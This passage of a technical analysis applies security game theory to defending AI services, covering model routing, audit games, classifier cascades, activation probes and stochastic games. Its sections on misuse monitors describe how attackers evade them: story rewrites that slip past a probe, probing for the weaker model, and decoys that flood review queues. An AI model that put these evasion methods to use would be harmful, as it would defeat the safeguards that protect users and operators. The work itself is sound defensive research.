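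But the operator then has to know how much of the protection lasts and how well it works. The same study looked for evidence of how well protection works in a database of terrorist attacks and in American security grants to cities from 2004 to 2012. It found that spending had mixed effects on whether attacks succeeded, and attributed this to scarce data. An AI operator has more incidents to learn from, but few of them may show what an attacker managed to keep.

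### Information that arrives during play

News justifies an extra stage only if it comes before the attack and would change the plan. Suppose the loss for code will be either 4 or 8, with equal probability, and the attacker knows which. If the operator has to fix its coverage before finding out, its best plan is 0.71 for medicines and 0.29 for code, with an expected loss of 4.29. If it learns the loss first, it can use the best plan for each case, and the expected loss falls by about 15%, to 3.65. News about the loss for email has no value while that loss stays below 3.75, because it wouldn't change the plan. An operator can run this calculation for every signal it might receive, such as user reports or a sudden rise in odd requests.

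Hospitals face a version of this problem when they check whether staff looked at patient records without good reason. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2019) studied 10 million record accesses at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, which produced more than 26,000 alerts. Alerts arrive through the day, and one daily budget has to cover all the audits. Their method decides in real time whether to warn the person requesting a record and how likely an audit should be. A one-stage plan without warnings did "substantially worse".

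This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, so it doesn't prove that real-time planning is better. The one-stage plan allocates the audits at the end of the day, when the auditor already knows every alert. The real-time method has less information, but it can send warnings that make some attackers give up. Much of its advantage probably comes from these warnings. An AI operator should therefore ask what it could do partway through an attack, as well as what it could learn. Yan and colleagues also count the loss from scaring away honest users, and an AI service that adds warnings would have to do the same.

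Attacks themselves provide information. *Tackling Sequential Attacks in Security Games* (Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues, 2019) models an attacker who strikes several targets in turn and a defender who moves its resources after seeing each strike. Both sides plan ahead, whereas earlier models mostly assumed a myopic attacker, who considers only the current stage. The paper's simulations measure how much attacking in sequence helps the attacker and hurts the defender.

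But the attacker controls this source. In *Deception in Finitely Repeated Security Games* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2019), a clever attacker chooses today's attacks partly to mislead a defender who learns from them. An attacker might target email for a week so that the operator moves its strong model there, then switch to attacking medicines. A plan that reacts to every attack can do worse than a fixed one, so the operator should try any reactive plan against testers who know how it reacts.

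### Attackers who watch and wait

Most attackers have to watch for a while to learn the defender's coverage, which the one-stage game assumes they already know. An, Brown and colleagues (2013), in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*, measured how much the defender loses by making this assumption. Kim and colleagues cite the study when they discuss audits that attackers can only partly observe.

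The attacker in this model starts with a belief about the defender's plan and incurs a cost for each observation. After each observation, it updates its belief and either strikes or observes again. An and colleagues compared three defence plans against this attacker: one that accounted for the attacker's choice of when to strike, one that assumed a fixed number of observations, and the ordinary one-stage plan. They averaged the results over 20 random games with five targets, one resource and payoffs between −10 and 10, using observation costs from 0.2 to 0.6. The plan that accounted for timing did best at every observation cost, and the one-stage plan did worst.

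This ranking is weaker evidence for the timing plan than it seems, because the plan's model of the attacker exactly matched the attacker in the test. In a harder test, the defender overestimated the observation cost by up to 0.2. The timing plan lost some of its advantage but still beat the other two plans, even when they used the correct cost.

For AI services, though, the study mostly supports keeping the one-stage plan. The attacker in the study stops looking when another observation would cost more than it could gain, and An and colleagues prove an upper limit on the number of observations. With their widest possible range of payoffs, the limit is about 45 at a cost of 0.4 per observation and about 2,000 at a cost of 0.01. Prompts are cheap, so a determined attacker can learn the odds well. In zero-sum tests, the coverage under the timing plan also moved towards the one-stage coverage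 as the observation cost fell.

Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia give a more general argument in *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*. They compare a "lazy" defender, who always plans for a fully informed attacker, with one who knows the attacker has made exactly *k* observations and plans accordingly. In a zero-sum game, the lazy defender's disadvantage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*k*. If payoffs run from −1 to 1 and one resource covers one target, their proof limits the disadvantage to about 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000. The lazy defender also never does worse than in the one-stage game, because misjudging the odds can't improve the attacker's choice.

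Neither guarantee holds for games that aren't zero-sum. Blum and colleagues construct a non-zero-sum game in which the disadvantage stays close to 0.5 even after many observations. The random games in the surveillance study weren't zero-sum either, which helps explain why ignoring limited observation did more harm there. Zero-sum payoffs are the safer default when an operator knows little about attackers' motives, and an operator that uses them can usually skip this extension.

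Watching can also reveal where protection is right now. Vorobeychik, An and Tambe (2012), in *Adversarial Patrolling Games*, point out that real attackers can often see where a patrol is and work out where it can go next, unlike the attacker in a one-stage game. Vorobeychik and Singh (2012), in *Computing Stackelberg Equilibria in Discounted Stochastic Games*, illustrate this with one boat patrolling five targets around New York Harbor. The boat can't travel directly between the two most valuable targets. They varied the discount factor from 0.1 to 0.999, where a higher factor means that a payoff one step later is worth more relative to the same payoff now. A patient attacker, for whom this factor is high, waits until the boat commits to one of those two targets and attacks when it is safe to do so.

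The same thing happens in an AI service if a conversation keeps the model it starts with. Suppose the router sends 62.5% of medicines conversations to the strong model, as planned. An attacker can open a conversation, ask a harmless question to find out which model answers, and start another conversation if it is the strong one. On average, the attacker finds the weak model in fewer than three conversations. The operator then loses 10 from the attack instead of the planned 3.75.

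An operator can test for this by opening many conversations from test accounts and checking whether it can predict which model will answer the next request from which models answered earlier ones. If it can, the simplest remedy is to choose a model at random, independently for each request, which restores the one-stage game without the need to model the attacker's patience. Some users will dislike switching models mid-conversation, and the new model may have to process the whole conversation again. Where those drawbacks are too serious, the operator needs a game that includes the current assignment.

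An attacker's patience alone is a weaker reason to add stages than it seems. In the two-period example with an equal split, an attacker waits only if it values a later strike more than half as much as an immediate one. If capacity can't move between periods, an operator in a zero-sum game can do no better against a waiting attacker than to minimise the loss in each period separately, because this also minimises the largest loss across periods.

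### Payoffs that change over time

Doubling the losses in the two-period example mattered only because the operator could move capacity between periods. If each period had been fixed at one unit, the best coverage would have been the same in both, and solving each period separately would have worked just as well.

*Computing Optimal Mixed Strategies for Security Games with Dynamic Payoffs* (Yin, Xu and colleagues, 2015) examines this condition for a defender with a fixed number of resources and targets whose values change through the day. For example, crowds may fill museums in the morning and bars in the evening. If resources can move between targets instantly, the defender can solve each moment as a separate one-stage game and still get the best possible result.

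Their worked example has one resource and three targets, with values of *t*, 10 − *t* and 5 − 0.5*t* as time *t* runs from 0 to 2. The second target is always worth twice as much as the third, so the best coverage stays at two-thirds for the second and one-third for the third. The first target needs no coverage because it is always worth less than the attacker's expected gain from attacking either of the others, which falls from 3.33 to 2.67. If the trends continued, the first target would start to need coverage at *t* = 2.5.

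When moving takes time, solving each moment separately no longer works, because a resource may have to leave one target early to reach another in time. Yin and colleagues give a method that finds a plan as close to the best one as the user specifies. In their experiments, plans from this method and from the one for instant moves did better than plans that assumed constant payoffs and plans that restricted moves to fixed times.

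An AI operator should compare how long it takes to move protection with how long the best coverage stays roughly the same. Changing the router's percentages takes seconds, so a daily cycle in the kinds of requests seldom justifies an extra stage. Training a pharmacist to review a new kind of answer may take weeks, so the operator has to begin before the need arises. This comparison assumes the operator can forecast the changes. If payoffs drift unpredictably, the operator needs to learn them as they change, and planning further ahead with the wrong payoffs can lead to worse decisions.

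### What extra stages cost

A larger game needs more estimates. The one-stage version of the three-task example uses three losses and a capacity limit. The two-period version uses six losses, the number of strikes and the attacker's patience. If the situation can also change between three states, and the defender has three possible actions and the attacker four (attack one of the tasks or wait), there are 36 combinations of state and actions. The operator has to estimate the chances of moving to each state from every combination. Before setting any payoffs, it therefore needs 72 independent numbers, many of which will describe situations that have never occurred.

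Computation also slows down. Vorobeychik and Singh solved 100 random games in which each player had only two actions per state. Going from five states to six raised the average time from 5 to 25 seconds for an approximate method and from 375 to 1,964 seconds for an exact formulation. The exact formulation found a usable solution in only 80% of cases. Computers and software have improved since 2012, but growth this steep soon outpaces those improvements. *Double-Oracle Deep Reinforcement Learning for Handling Exponential Action Space* (Tan, 2022) notes that when attacks come in sequence, the number of possible defender actions grows exponentially with the number of time steps. A defender who covers one of three tasks at each of ten steps has 59,049 possible sequences.

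The methods that made one-stage games practical at large scale may not work for multi-stage games. In their 2018 survey, Sinha and colleagues list nine families of methods. Four of these can handle play over several steps, but none of the four is among the methods they list for very large games.

Some sequences are much easier to handle, particularly when only the attacker acts more than once. In *Security Games on Series-Parallel Attack Graphs with Adaptive Attackers* (Tan, 2026), the defender sets its allocation once, and the attacker then tries to get past one control after another, choosing each based on what has worked so far. If the routes to the target consist of steps joined in series or in parallel, the attacker's best policy is to score each available control and always try the one with the highest score. Computing this policy takes polynomial time. An operator can therefore model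 a multi-step attack without having to change its own plan at every step.

Plans over several periods are also harder to explain. A one-stage plan is a short list of percentages that a manager can check. The best two-period plan against one strike cuts coverage of code in the first period from 0.375 to 0.17 to save capacity for later. If an attack on code succeeds in that period, the operator will have to justify having just reduced protection there, based on a forecast that nobody can yet check.

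An operator can do a rough two-period calculation like the one above in a few minutes and compare the likely gain with the effect of errors already in its one-stage game. In the example, planning across periods saves 2.5 against a single strike, while underestimating code's loss by 2 adds 0.56 to the operator's loss, so the extra stage deserves attention first. If losses rose by only 10% in the second period, moving capacity would save just 0.20, and the operator would do better to improve its estimate for code.

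## Adding a cheap first check before the costly one

The smallest useful extension of the one-stage game lets the defender check the same attack twice. The defender uses a first check that takes few resources to search for clues, then a scarcer second check to follow them up. The defender has to know how often the first check is right, but doesn't have to forecast next week's losses.

Liu and Shen (2026) analyze this case in *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games*. They build on *Audit Games* (2013), a one-stage model of inspections such as hospital checks on who opens patient records.

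### The two-stage audit game

The defender first announces a plan for both checks. The attacker studies the plan and picks one target. The defender then investigates some of the targets, sees which ones produce a clue, and audits targets with probabilities that depend on those clues. A target counts as covered if the defender audits it.

Investigations and audits have separate budgets. The audit budget limits only the average number of audits, so the number on a particular day can exceed it.

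An investigated target produces a clue with probability *p* if the attacker chose it and with a lower probability *q* if not. These are the true and false clue rates. A target that the defender doesn't investigate never produces a clue. Suppose the defender investigates a target with probability *x*, audits it with probability *y*₁ after a clue, and audits it with probability *y*₀ otherwise. If the attacker strikes that target, its coverage is

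*c* = *xp* × *y*₁ + (1 − *xp*) × *y*₀.

Suppose there are ten targets, a true clue rate of 80% and a false clue rate of 10%. The defender investigates all ten and audits only those with a clue, so every target has coverage of 0.8. If the attacker strikes one, the defender expects to carry out 0.8 audits there and 0.1 at each of the other nine, or 1.7 in total. Without clues, the same coverage would take 8 audits, and 1.7 audits would give each target coverage of only 0.17.

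All the savings come from the nine targets that the attacker left alone. At each of them, an investigation reduces the expected number of audits from 0.8 to 0.1. An investigation can therefore save at most *p* − *q* audits, which is 0.7 here, so the first check is worth having only if it costs less than 70% as much as an audit.

| Coverage of every target | Expected audits with clues | Expected audits without clues |
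|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.85 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 1.70 | 8 |
| 0.9 | 5.85 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 10.00 | 10 |

Raising coverage above the true clue rate takes many audits, because the defender then has to audit targets that produced no clue, nearly all of which are harmless.

The same first check would help a lot in the three-task example. There, the losses are 10 for medicines, 6 for code and 2 for email, and the strong model can take a third of all requests. Assume the tasks have equal traffic and a free classifier flags 80% of hostile requests and 10% of harmless ones. Sending every flagged request to the strong model uses less than a third of its capacity and lowers the expected loss from 3.75 to 2. If the operator uses the rest of the capacity on unflagged requests and solves the game again, the loss falls to 0.89, with coverage of 0.91 for medicines, 0.85 for code and 0.55 for email.

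### Computing the plan

A full plan has to specify what to audit after every possible pattern of clues. With *n* targets there are 2^*n* patterns, which is 1,024 for ten targets and about 10¹⁵ for fifty. Liu and Shen prove that some optimal plan bases each target's audit probability on at most two clues, its own and the one at the target the attacker will choose. Clues at different targets are independent in the model, so the defender can average over the other clues without changing either player's payoff or the expected cost. For ten targets, that leaves 38 probabilities to choose instead of 10,240.

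The problem is still non-convex because coverage depends on *x* multiplied by *y*₁, so a solver can get stuck on a plan that beats all similar plans but isn't the best one. Coverage is zero if the defender investigates everything but ignores the clues, or would act on every clue but never investigates. The plan halfway between these two has coverage of 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2.

Liu and Shen therefore restrict the defender to "independent" strategies, in which each target's audit probability depends only on its own clue. The best of these may be worse than the best unrestricted plan, but it is easier to find and to run. They prove that the defender can always audit after a clue without doing worse, so *y*₁ = 1. Fixing the most that the attacker can gain determines the coverage each target needs, as in the one-stage game, and the coverage formula then gives *y*₀ for any choice of *x*. The algorithm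 then finds the investigations that minimize the audit budget needed. Lowering the attacker's gain never reduces that budget, so the algorithm can use binary search to find the lowest gain the defender's budget allows. It repeats this search for every target the attacker might choose and keeps the best plan.

Liu and Shen describe the problem at each step as a second-order cone programme, a convex type that solvers handle quickly, but this appears to be a mistake. At coverage of 0.8, a harmless target in the example takes 0.8 audits if the defender never investigates it, 0.1 if it always does, and 0.68 if it does so half the time. Investigating each of two such targets half the time therefore takes 1.37 audits, while always investigating one and never the other takes only 0.90. This couldn't happen in a convex minimisation problem, where an even mix of two plans never takes more audits than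 their average. The programme also contains an equation where a cone constraint needs an inequality, and relaxing the equation would let the computed number of audits fall without limit. The solver in their experiments, Gurobi 11.0, can handle non-convex problems, so the results may well be right, but fast computation isn't guaranteed. The midpoint in the printed algorithm is also wrong, because it is half the difference between the two bounds instead of half their sum.

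An operator can avoid the difficulty by keeping a record of which targets it investigated. The independent strategy treats "investigated, no clue" and "not investigated" alike. If the plan sets a separate audit probability for each case, a target investigated half the time takes 0.45 audits on average, halfway between 0.1 and 0.8. The operator can then choose the probability of each combination directly, such as investigating a target and auditing it if a clue appears. Coverage and resource use are linear in these probabilities, so solving one linear programme per target gives the best plan of this kind.

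The paper proves that the defender never needs to investigate the target it expects the attacker to choose, because auditing that target directly uses the same resources. This is true only if the attacker chooses that target. If the defender in the example audits one target directly and the attacker strikes another, the expected number of audits is 2.4 instead of 1.7. The result is a poor guide for AI services, which receive mostly harmless requests for every task and so should screen them all.

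### How much the first check gained in experiments

Liu and Shen compared their plan with the best one-stage plan on the same audit budget, averaging the results over 100 random games. They drew rewards between 0 and 1, penalties between −1 and 0, and audit costs and true clue rates between 0 and 1. One experiment had 50 targets, an audit budget of 5 and an investigation budget of 0.1. Investigations cost 10% to 50% as much as audits, and the false clue rate was 10% to 50% of the true clue rate. Another experiment had 30 to 50 targets, audit budgets of 1 or 3, and investigation budgets from 0.05 to 0.5.

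They report "significant" gains for the defender when investigations are cheap and accurate, but show the size of these gains only in charts. The gains are limited because an investigation saves at most *p* − *q* audits. In the first experiment's most favourable setting, an investigation budget of 0.1 helps the defender no more than raising the audit budget from 5 to 5.9. In the least favourable setting, it saves no more than it costs.

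A third experiment measured how much a one-stage defender would have to spend to do equally well. With an audit budget of 1 and an investigation budget of 0.01 to 0.05, the investigations saved more than they cost at every level of accuracy tested. Investigation costs varied randomly between targets, so the defender could pick targets that cost almost nothing to investigate. In all three experiments, the defender knew the clue rates exactly and the attacker couldn't change them.

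*Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) also uses suspicious signals in place of some random audits. It models one party auditing another that runs AI models on its behalf. When the auditor responds moderately to these signals, the baseline audit rate needed to deter cheating falls from 0.370 to 0.145.

### Classifier cascades in AI services

AI companies already run a light classifier before a heavier one, an arrangement called a classifier cascade. Since nearly all traffic is harmless, the light classifier's false clue rate largely determines how many requests reach the heavier one. If a million requests include 100 attacks, a light classifier with the clue rates in the example would send about 100,000 requests to the heavier one to catch 80 attacks.

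The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes four successive systems for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first checks the user's input and the model's output separately. The second, an "exchange classifier", reads the output together with the input. The third puts a smaller classifier, about a third of the size, in front of the exchange classifier. The fourth replaces that smaller classifier with a linear probe, which reads the protected model's internal activations and so reuses computation the model has already done.

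Paid testers tried to break each system. In the table, a serious flaw is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Compute, relative to the oldest | Serious flaws found | Flaws per 1,000 test queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
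| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then heavy one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then heavy classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The first cascade needed 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, but a newer heavy classifier and better software account for a factor of three, leaving about 1.8 for the cascade itself. It sent only about 10% of traffic to the heavy classifier, but the small classifier processed all traffic and used 77% of the compute, so the first check's compute matters more than the second's. The probe removed most of the small classifier's compute, and total compute fell by another factor of eight.

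The evidence on robustness is weaker than it looks in the table. One flaw in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, a range that includes the rates for all four systems. The protected model also differed between tests, as did the questions and bounties for the cascades. Experts outside the bounty programme broke the first cascade with attacks that worked across questions, although they needed automated tools and much effort. The figures do support the more modest conclusion that the cascades saved a lot of compute without an obvious loss of protection.

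Assuming nearly all refused requests were harmless, false refusals rose slightly when the probe was added, from 0.036% to 0.050% of traffic. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, so the second stage cleared roughly 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. The first check can flag many harmless requests because the users who sent them normally still get an answer.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind use the probe's result alone when its score is very low or very high, and call a language model only for scores in between. This combination called the language model on about 8% of prompts and made fewer weighted errors than the language model alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The uncertainty ranges are wide, and the weighting counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed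 attack. An operator more worried about attacks would set different thresholds and pay for more second checks.

Later stages can still use a lot of compute. In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass concerns to automated investigators that use increasing amounts of compute, and then to staff. OpenAI estimates the overhead at about 20% of the compute being monitored. This system is meant to detect misbehaviour by the models themselves during training and testing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a parallel system for all external use of that model with tools, which also has a "significant compute cost".

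Long conversations are one reason the second check can take so much computation. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) notes that the computation needed to reread the whole conversation at every step grows with the square of its length. Over 100 equally long messages, a monitor that rereads everything at each message reads 5,050 messages' worth of text, while one that reads each message once reads 100. It makes sense to leave the full rereading to the second check, and to run that check only after the first one finds something suspicious.

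### Attacks that the first check misses

An attack that the first check doesn't flag never reaches the second, so an attacker only has to get past the first, which is usually the weaker of the two. Kramár and colleagues had a language model rewrite cyberattack requests as parts of a story. The probe they chose caught 91% of the plain requests but only 58% of the rewritten ones. The rewriting wasn't designed to evade the probe, so an attacker who could test disguises against it would probably do better.

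In the three-task example, suppose attackers find a disguise that halves the true clue rate to 40%. If the operator only follows up clues, coverage of medicines falls to 0.4 and the expected loss rises to 6, well above the 3.75 it would face with no first check. The plan that also sends some unflagged requests to the strong model has a loss of 2.67. If the disguise works every time, that plan's loss rises to 4.45, but it is lower than the one-stage plan's as long as the classifier catches at least 16% of attacks. Random second checks on unflagged traffic limit the damage when the first check fails and help the operator discover the failure, even though they look wasteful in ordinary operation.

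Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, tested a probe made by Reflection AI on recorded attacks that had beaten the company's Beam model. Counting flagged attacks as blocked reduced the success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The probe missed at least one successful attack for 16 of the 88 kinds of harmful behaviour. The attacking system had never received feedback from the probe, so the probe would probably do worse against attackers who adapt to it.

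The second check can also dismiss correct flags from the first. In long sessions where a model works with tools, the probe of Alfano and colleagues detected 93.1% of harmful passages, while the much larger language model Kimi K3 detected 72.7%, with both set to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in validation. If Kimi K3 made the final decision at that setting, the cascade could catch at most 72.7%, less than the probe alone. On isolated requests, the larger models did better when false alarms had to be rare. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that the larger model is more accurate.

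Two checks work best together when they make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from their probe and a separate classifier agreed less than scores from two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe with a classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers. For flagged exchanges, their final system averages the scores of the probe and the heavy classifier, so the probe's score still affects the decision.

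### False clues that use up the second budget

Liu and Shen's budget limits the average number of audits, but reviewers and servers can handle only so many at once. Suppose the defender with ten targets can carry out at most two audits, and chooses among clues at random when there are more than two. Coverage falls from 0.80 to 0.73. If an attacker can send decoys that raise the false clue rate at the other nine targets to 50%, coverage falls to 0.32, although the first check still detects 80% of attacks.

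Decoys may be easy to make. *Detecting high stakes interactions with activation probes* reports that a probe treated a conversation as high-stakes because of a harmless remark about taking a food delivery through an emergency exit. An attacker could easily fill a queue with such messages without breaking any rule.

False clues can also increase without an attacker. One of the probes Kramár and colleagues tested flagged 1.12% of ordinary short prompts but 82.14% of very long ones. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% and 1.23% respectively. Alfano and colleagues' probe, kept at a single setting, flagged 0.56% of harmless sessions in a public collection of coding work, 6.9% in deployment data and about 19% in one outside supplier's test data, though the last figure is very uncertain. An operator that planned its second budget around the 0.56% rate would run out of capacity after a change in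 customers.

Such changes break the assumption that clues are independent, because they set off false clues at many targets at once. Suppose that on one day in ten, a new coding tool makes all nine harmless targets in the example produce a clue, and on other days none do. The average number of audits needed is still 1.7. But with a limit of two audits, coverage is 0.80 on ordinary days and only 0.16 on days when the tool causes false clues, and an attacker who notices the tool will wait for one of those days.

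Several simultaneous attackers strain the budget in the same way. In the example, three attacks on different targets raise the expected number of audits from 1.7 to 3.1, and the single-attacker game does not specify how to allocate them. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) notes that finding the best commitment is computationally hard even with two followers.

A partial remedy is to cap how much of the second budget each type of clue can use. *Get Your Workload in Order* (2018) studies audits that review types of alert in a chosen order. In its model, harmless alerts early in the order can use up the budget before later types are reviewed, so its plans set a limit for each type as well as the order. In an AI service, a limit on email clues would keep a flood of them from displacing the review of medicine clues, but a flood of medicine clues could still displace others of the same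 type. Yan and colleagues go further and adjust the remaining budget after every alert.

The operator must also decide in advance what to do with flagged requests that nobody has capacity to check. Letting them through gives attackers a reason to flood the queue, but if the operator refuses them, a flood would block honest users. For medicines, where a missed attack does the most harm, the operator could send a cautious standard answer until capacity returns. For email, it could let the requests through.

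## Modelling a deployment that changes over time

If reviewers' overtime comes out of a monthly budget, a flood of false clues this week leaves less of it for next week. Attackers may also keep stolen accounts, and the operator may release a new model. A game that covers several periods has to record such facts and describe how they change.

### Stochastic games

The standard model for a deployment that changes over time is the stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe it as the first general dynamic model of a game. Zhu (2025), in *Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI*, considers it particularly suitable for intrusions that progress step by step and defences that change during an attack.

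In *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2022) define a stochastic game by its players, states, actions, transition probabilities, payoffs and discount factor. A state describes the situation at the start of a stage, such as which accounts attackers control. The transition probabilities give the chance of moving to each possible next state. Both these probabilities and the payoffs depend on the current state and the players' actions in that state.

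The discount factor, δ, ranges from 0, where future payoffs have no weight, to 1. *Uptake of Diagnostic Tests by Livestock Farmers* explains that with a factor of 1, next year's payoff counts as much as this year's. A game with no fixed end needs a factor below 1 to keep the total payoff finite.

A player's continuation value in a state is what it can expect from that point on:

*V*(current state) = payoff now + δ × (average *V* of the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities).

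With a single state and a discount factor of 0, only the immediate payoff counts, so the game is an ordinary one-stage game. The equation has the same form for a security game, although the attacker in a security game sees the coverage before acting, while the players in Deng and colleagues' definition move at the same time.

Suppose the three-task service runs for two weeks and its coding tool starts intact. An attack on uncovered code in the first week compromises the tool for the second week, raising the loss from another such attack from 6 to 12. The discount factor is 1.

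The second week is the last, so it is a one-stage game in each state. The lowest possible loss is 3.75 if the tool is intact and 5.45 if it is compromised. A compromised tool therefore adds 1.70 to next week's loss, and the operator should plan the first week as though an attack on uncovered code caused a loss of 7.70. The best coverage is then 0.56 for medicines and 0.44 for code, and the total loss over both weeks is 8.10. If the operator uses the ordinary one-stage plan in the first week, an attacker who thinks ahead attacks code and the total is 8.57.

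The figure of 1.70 assumes that the operator moves coverage to code once the tool is compromised. If the operator kept its old plan, the extra loss would be 3.75. The operator therefore has to solve the second week's game before it can plan the first week.

### What belongs in the state

A fact belongs in the state only if it changes someone's later payoffs or options, or helps to predict such a change. *On State Variables, Bandit Problems and POMDPs* (Powell, 2020) defines a state as whatever is necessary and sufficient to compute costs, constraints and transitions. Powell's example is a battery that trades electricity with the grid. If tomorrow's price depends on the last three prices, all three belong in the state, even though only today's price determines the cost of buying today.

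The table applies the rule to an AI service.

| Fact | Include it if | Leave it out if |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining review budget | Unused reviews carry over | The budget resets before the next decision |
| Models in use | Replacing a model takes longer than one period | The operator can switch at once, which makes the model an action |
| Compromised accounts or tools | Attackers can still use them | The operator has closed the accounts and undone the changes |
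| Release phase | Losses or users differ by phase, and events decide when the next phase starts | The dates are fixed, so the operator can simply set payoffs by date |
| Damage so far | Further damage would trigger a fine or a shutdown | It has no effect on later losses |

An event that does no damage by itself can still belong in the model's state if it gives the attacker a new option. *CSLE* (2026) models an attack on a computer network in which each machine has three variables: whether the attacker has discovered it, whether the attacker has compromised it, and the defender's current setting for it. Discovery is included because the attacker can compromise only machines it has discovered. For an AI service, the equivalent might be learning which wording gets past the router.

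Economists mostly chose states case by case until Maskin and Tirole (2001), in *Markov Perfect Equilibrium I. Observable Actions*, showed how to derive them from the game. They put two histories in the same state if every player would rank its remaining plans the same way after either one, as long as the other players also ignore the difference between the two histories. They use the coarsest grouping that meets this condition. Past losses don't affect the state because they change a player's total payoff but not how it ranks its remaining plans.

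By this test, an event that doubles every later loss doesn't create a new state either, because the best plan from then on stays the same. But if earlier decisions can affect whether the doubling happens, the operator should still include it in the model, because it changes how bad it would be to reach that situation.

Maskin and Tirole's rule also leaves out facts that matter only because the other player reacts to them. Suppose attackers stay away for a month after the operator announces a wave of bans, although its defences haven't changed. The rule excludes the announcement. The economist Ariel Rubinstein objected to a similar assumption in bargaining models, arguing that if someone has demanded 60% seventeen times in a row, the other side should expect the same demand again. Maskin and Tirole agree, but they see this as a game in which players are unsure about each other and update their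 beliefs. If an operator's bans deter attackers, its model should therefore include what attackers believe about the operator, rather than a list of old announcements.

Putting too much in the state can make a model impractical. *CoER* (2026) models attacks on an AI agent through the text its tools return. Its state includes the condition of the tools, both sides' full histories, the places where the attacker has already had a chance to attack, whose turn it is and the remaining budget. This guarantees that the next state depends only on the current state and action. But with full histories in the state, hardly any two situations are the same, so an operator could learn little about one from its records of another, and the number of states would soon be too large to handle.

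Leaving too much out of the state is harder to notice. Powell makes two claims that seem to conflict: in every properly modelled problem, the current state is enough to predict what follows, and any model of a real problem may lack this property. An operator can check its model against its logs. If last month's events still help to predict next week's damage once the current state is known, the state is missing something.

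### Facts the operator can't see

The operator often doesn't know whether an account is compromised. In that case, Powell's state includes a belief, meaning the probabilities the operator gives to the facts it can't observe. Suppose one account in ten is compromised, and a weekly audit produces a warning for 80% of compromised accounts and 10% of others. After one warning, the probability that the account is compromised rises from 10% to 47%. After a second, it rises to 88%, provided the warnings are independent given the account's true status. A first week without a warning would instead have lowered it from 10% to 2.4%. The operator can store this probability instead of the account's whole audit record.

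The calculation depends on attackers behaving as they did when the operator measured the 80%. An attacker who knows about the audits may do nothing suspicious for a few weeks so that the belief falls and the operator reduces its coverage.

Attackers can be uncertain too. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (2026) includes a network of AI agents in which any agent may be compromised, and a compromised agent can infect those that read its output. The defender sees only noisy audit signals. The attacker can't see when the defender resets an agent, so it has to spend effort probing to learn which agents it still controls. An operator that resets agents secretly can therefore benefit even from resetting a clean one, because the attacker can no longer be sure which agents it controls.

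### Turning each stage back into a one-stage game

The method used in the coding-tool example applies more generally. Iqbal and colleagues describe it for a game of attrition in a paper first posted in December 2025 and since revised. The state is the set of assets that still exist. In each period, the defender announces its coverage for that period only. The attacker sees the coverage and strikes one asset, which is destroyed unless it is covered.

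Let *S* be the current set of assets, *S* − *n* the set without asset *n*, and *c* the coverage of asset *n*. *V* is the attacker's continuation value with one period fewer to play. If the attacker strikes asset *n*, it expects

(1 − *c*) × [payoff if uncovered + δ*V*(*S* − *n*)] + *c* × [payoff if covered + δ*V*(*S*)].

This is the one-stage formula with a different number in each bracket. The defender's payoff changes in the same way, using its own continuation values. Iqbal and colleagues call the change a continuation adjustment. The defender starts with the last period, where all continuation values are zero, and solves an ordinary one-stage game for every set of assets that could be left. It adds the discounted results to the payoffs of the period before, solves again, and repeats this back to the first period.

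An AI operator can use the same method when attacks don't destroy anything, by replacing *V*(*S* − *n*) with the average value of the states that a successful attack might lead to. This requires the next state to depend only on which target the attacker chose and whether it was covered. A review budget that carries over breaks this condition, because covering a target uses some of the budget whether or not the attacker chooses that target. The operator can handle this by solving the one-stage game for each amount it might use today, adding the value of what would be left, and choosing the amount with the best total.

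### When protection invites an attack

Iqbal and colleagues work through a game with three assets, two periods, a discount factor of 1 and enough capacity to cover one asset at a time. The attacker has to strike in both periods. The last two columns give first-period coverage for a defender who ignores the second period and for one who plans ahead.

| Asset | Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered | Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered | Short-sighted coverage | Forward-looking coverage |
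|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 / −6 | 0 / 1 | 5/13 (0.38) | 0 |
| 2 | 5 / −6 | −7 / 4 | 4/13 (0.31) | 377/836 (0.45) |
| 3 | 6 / −1 | −7 / 4 | 4/13 (0.31) | 377/836 (0.45) |

The short-sighted defender protects asset 1 the most. The forward-looking one gives it nothing and leaves almost 10% of its capacity unused.

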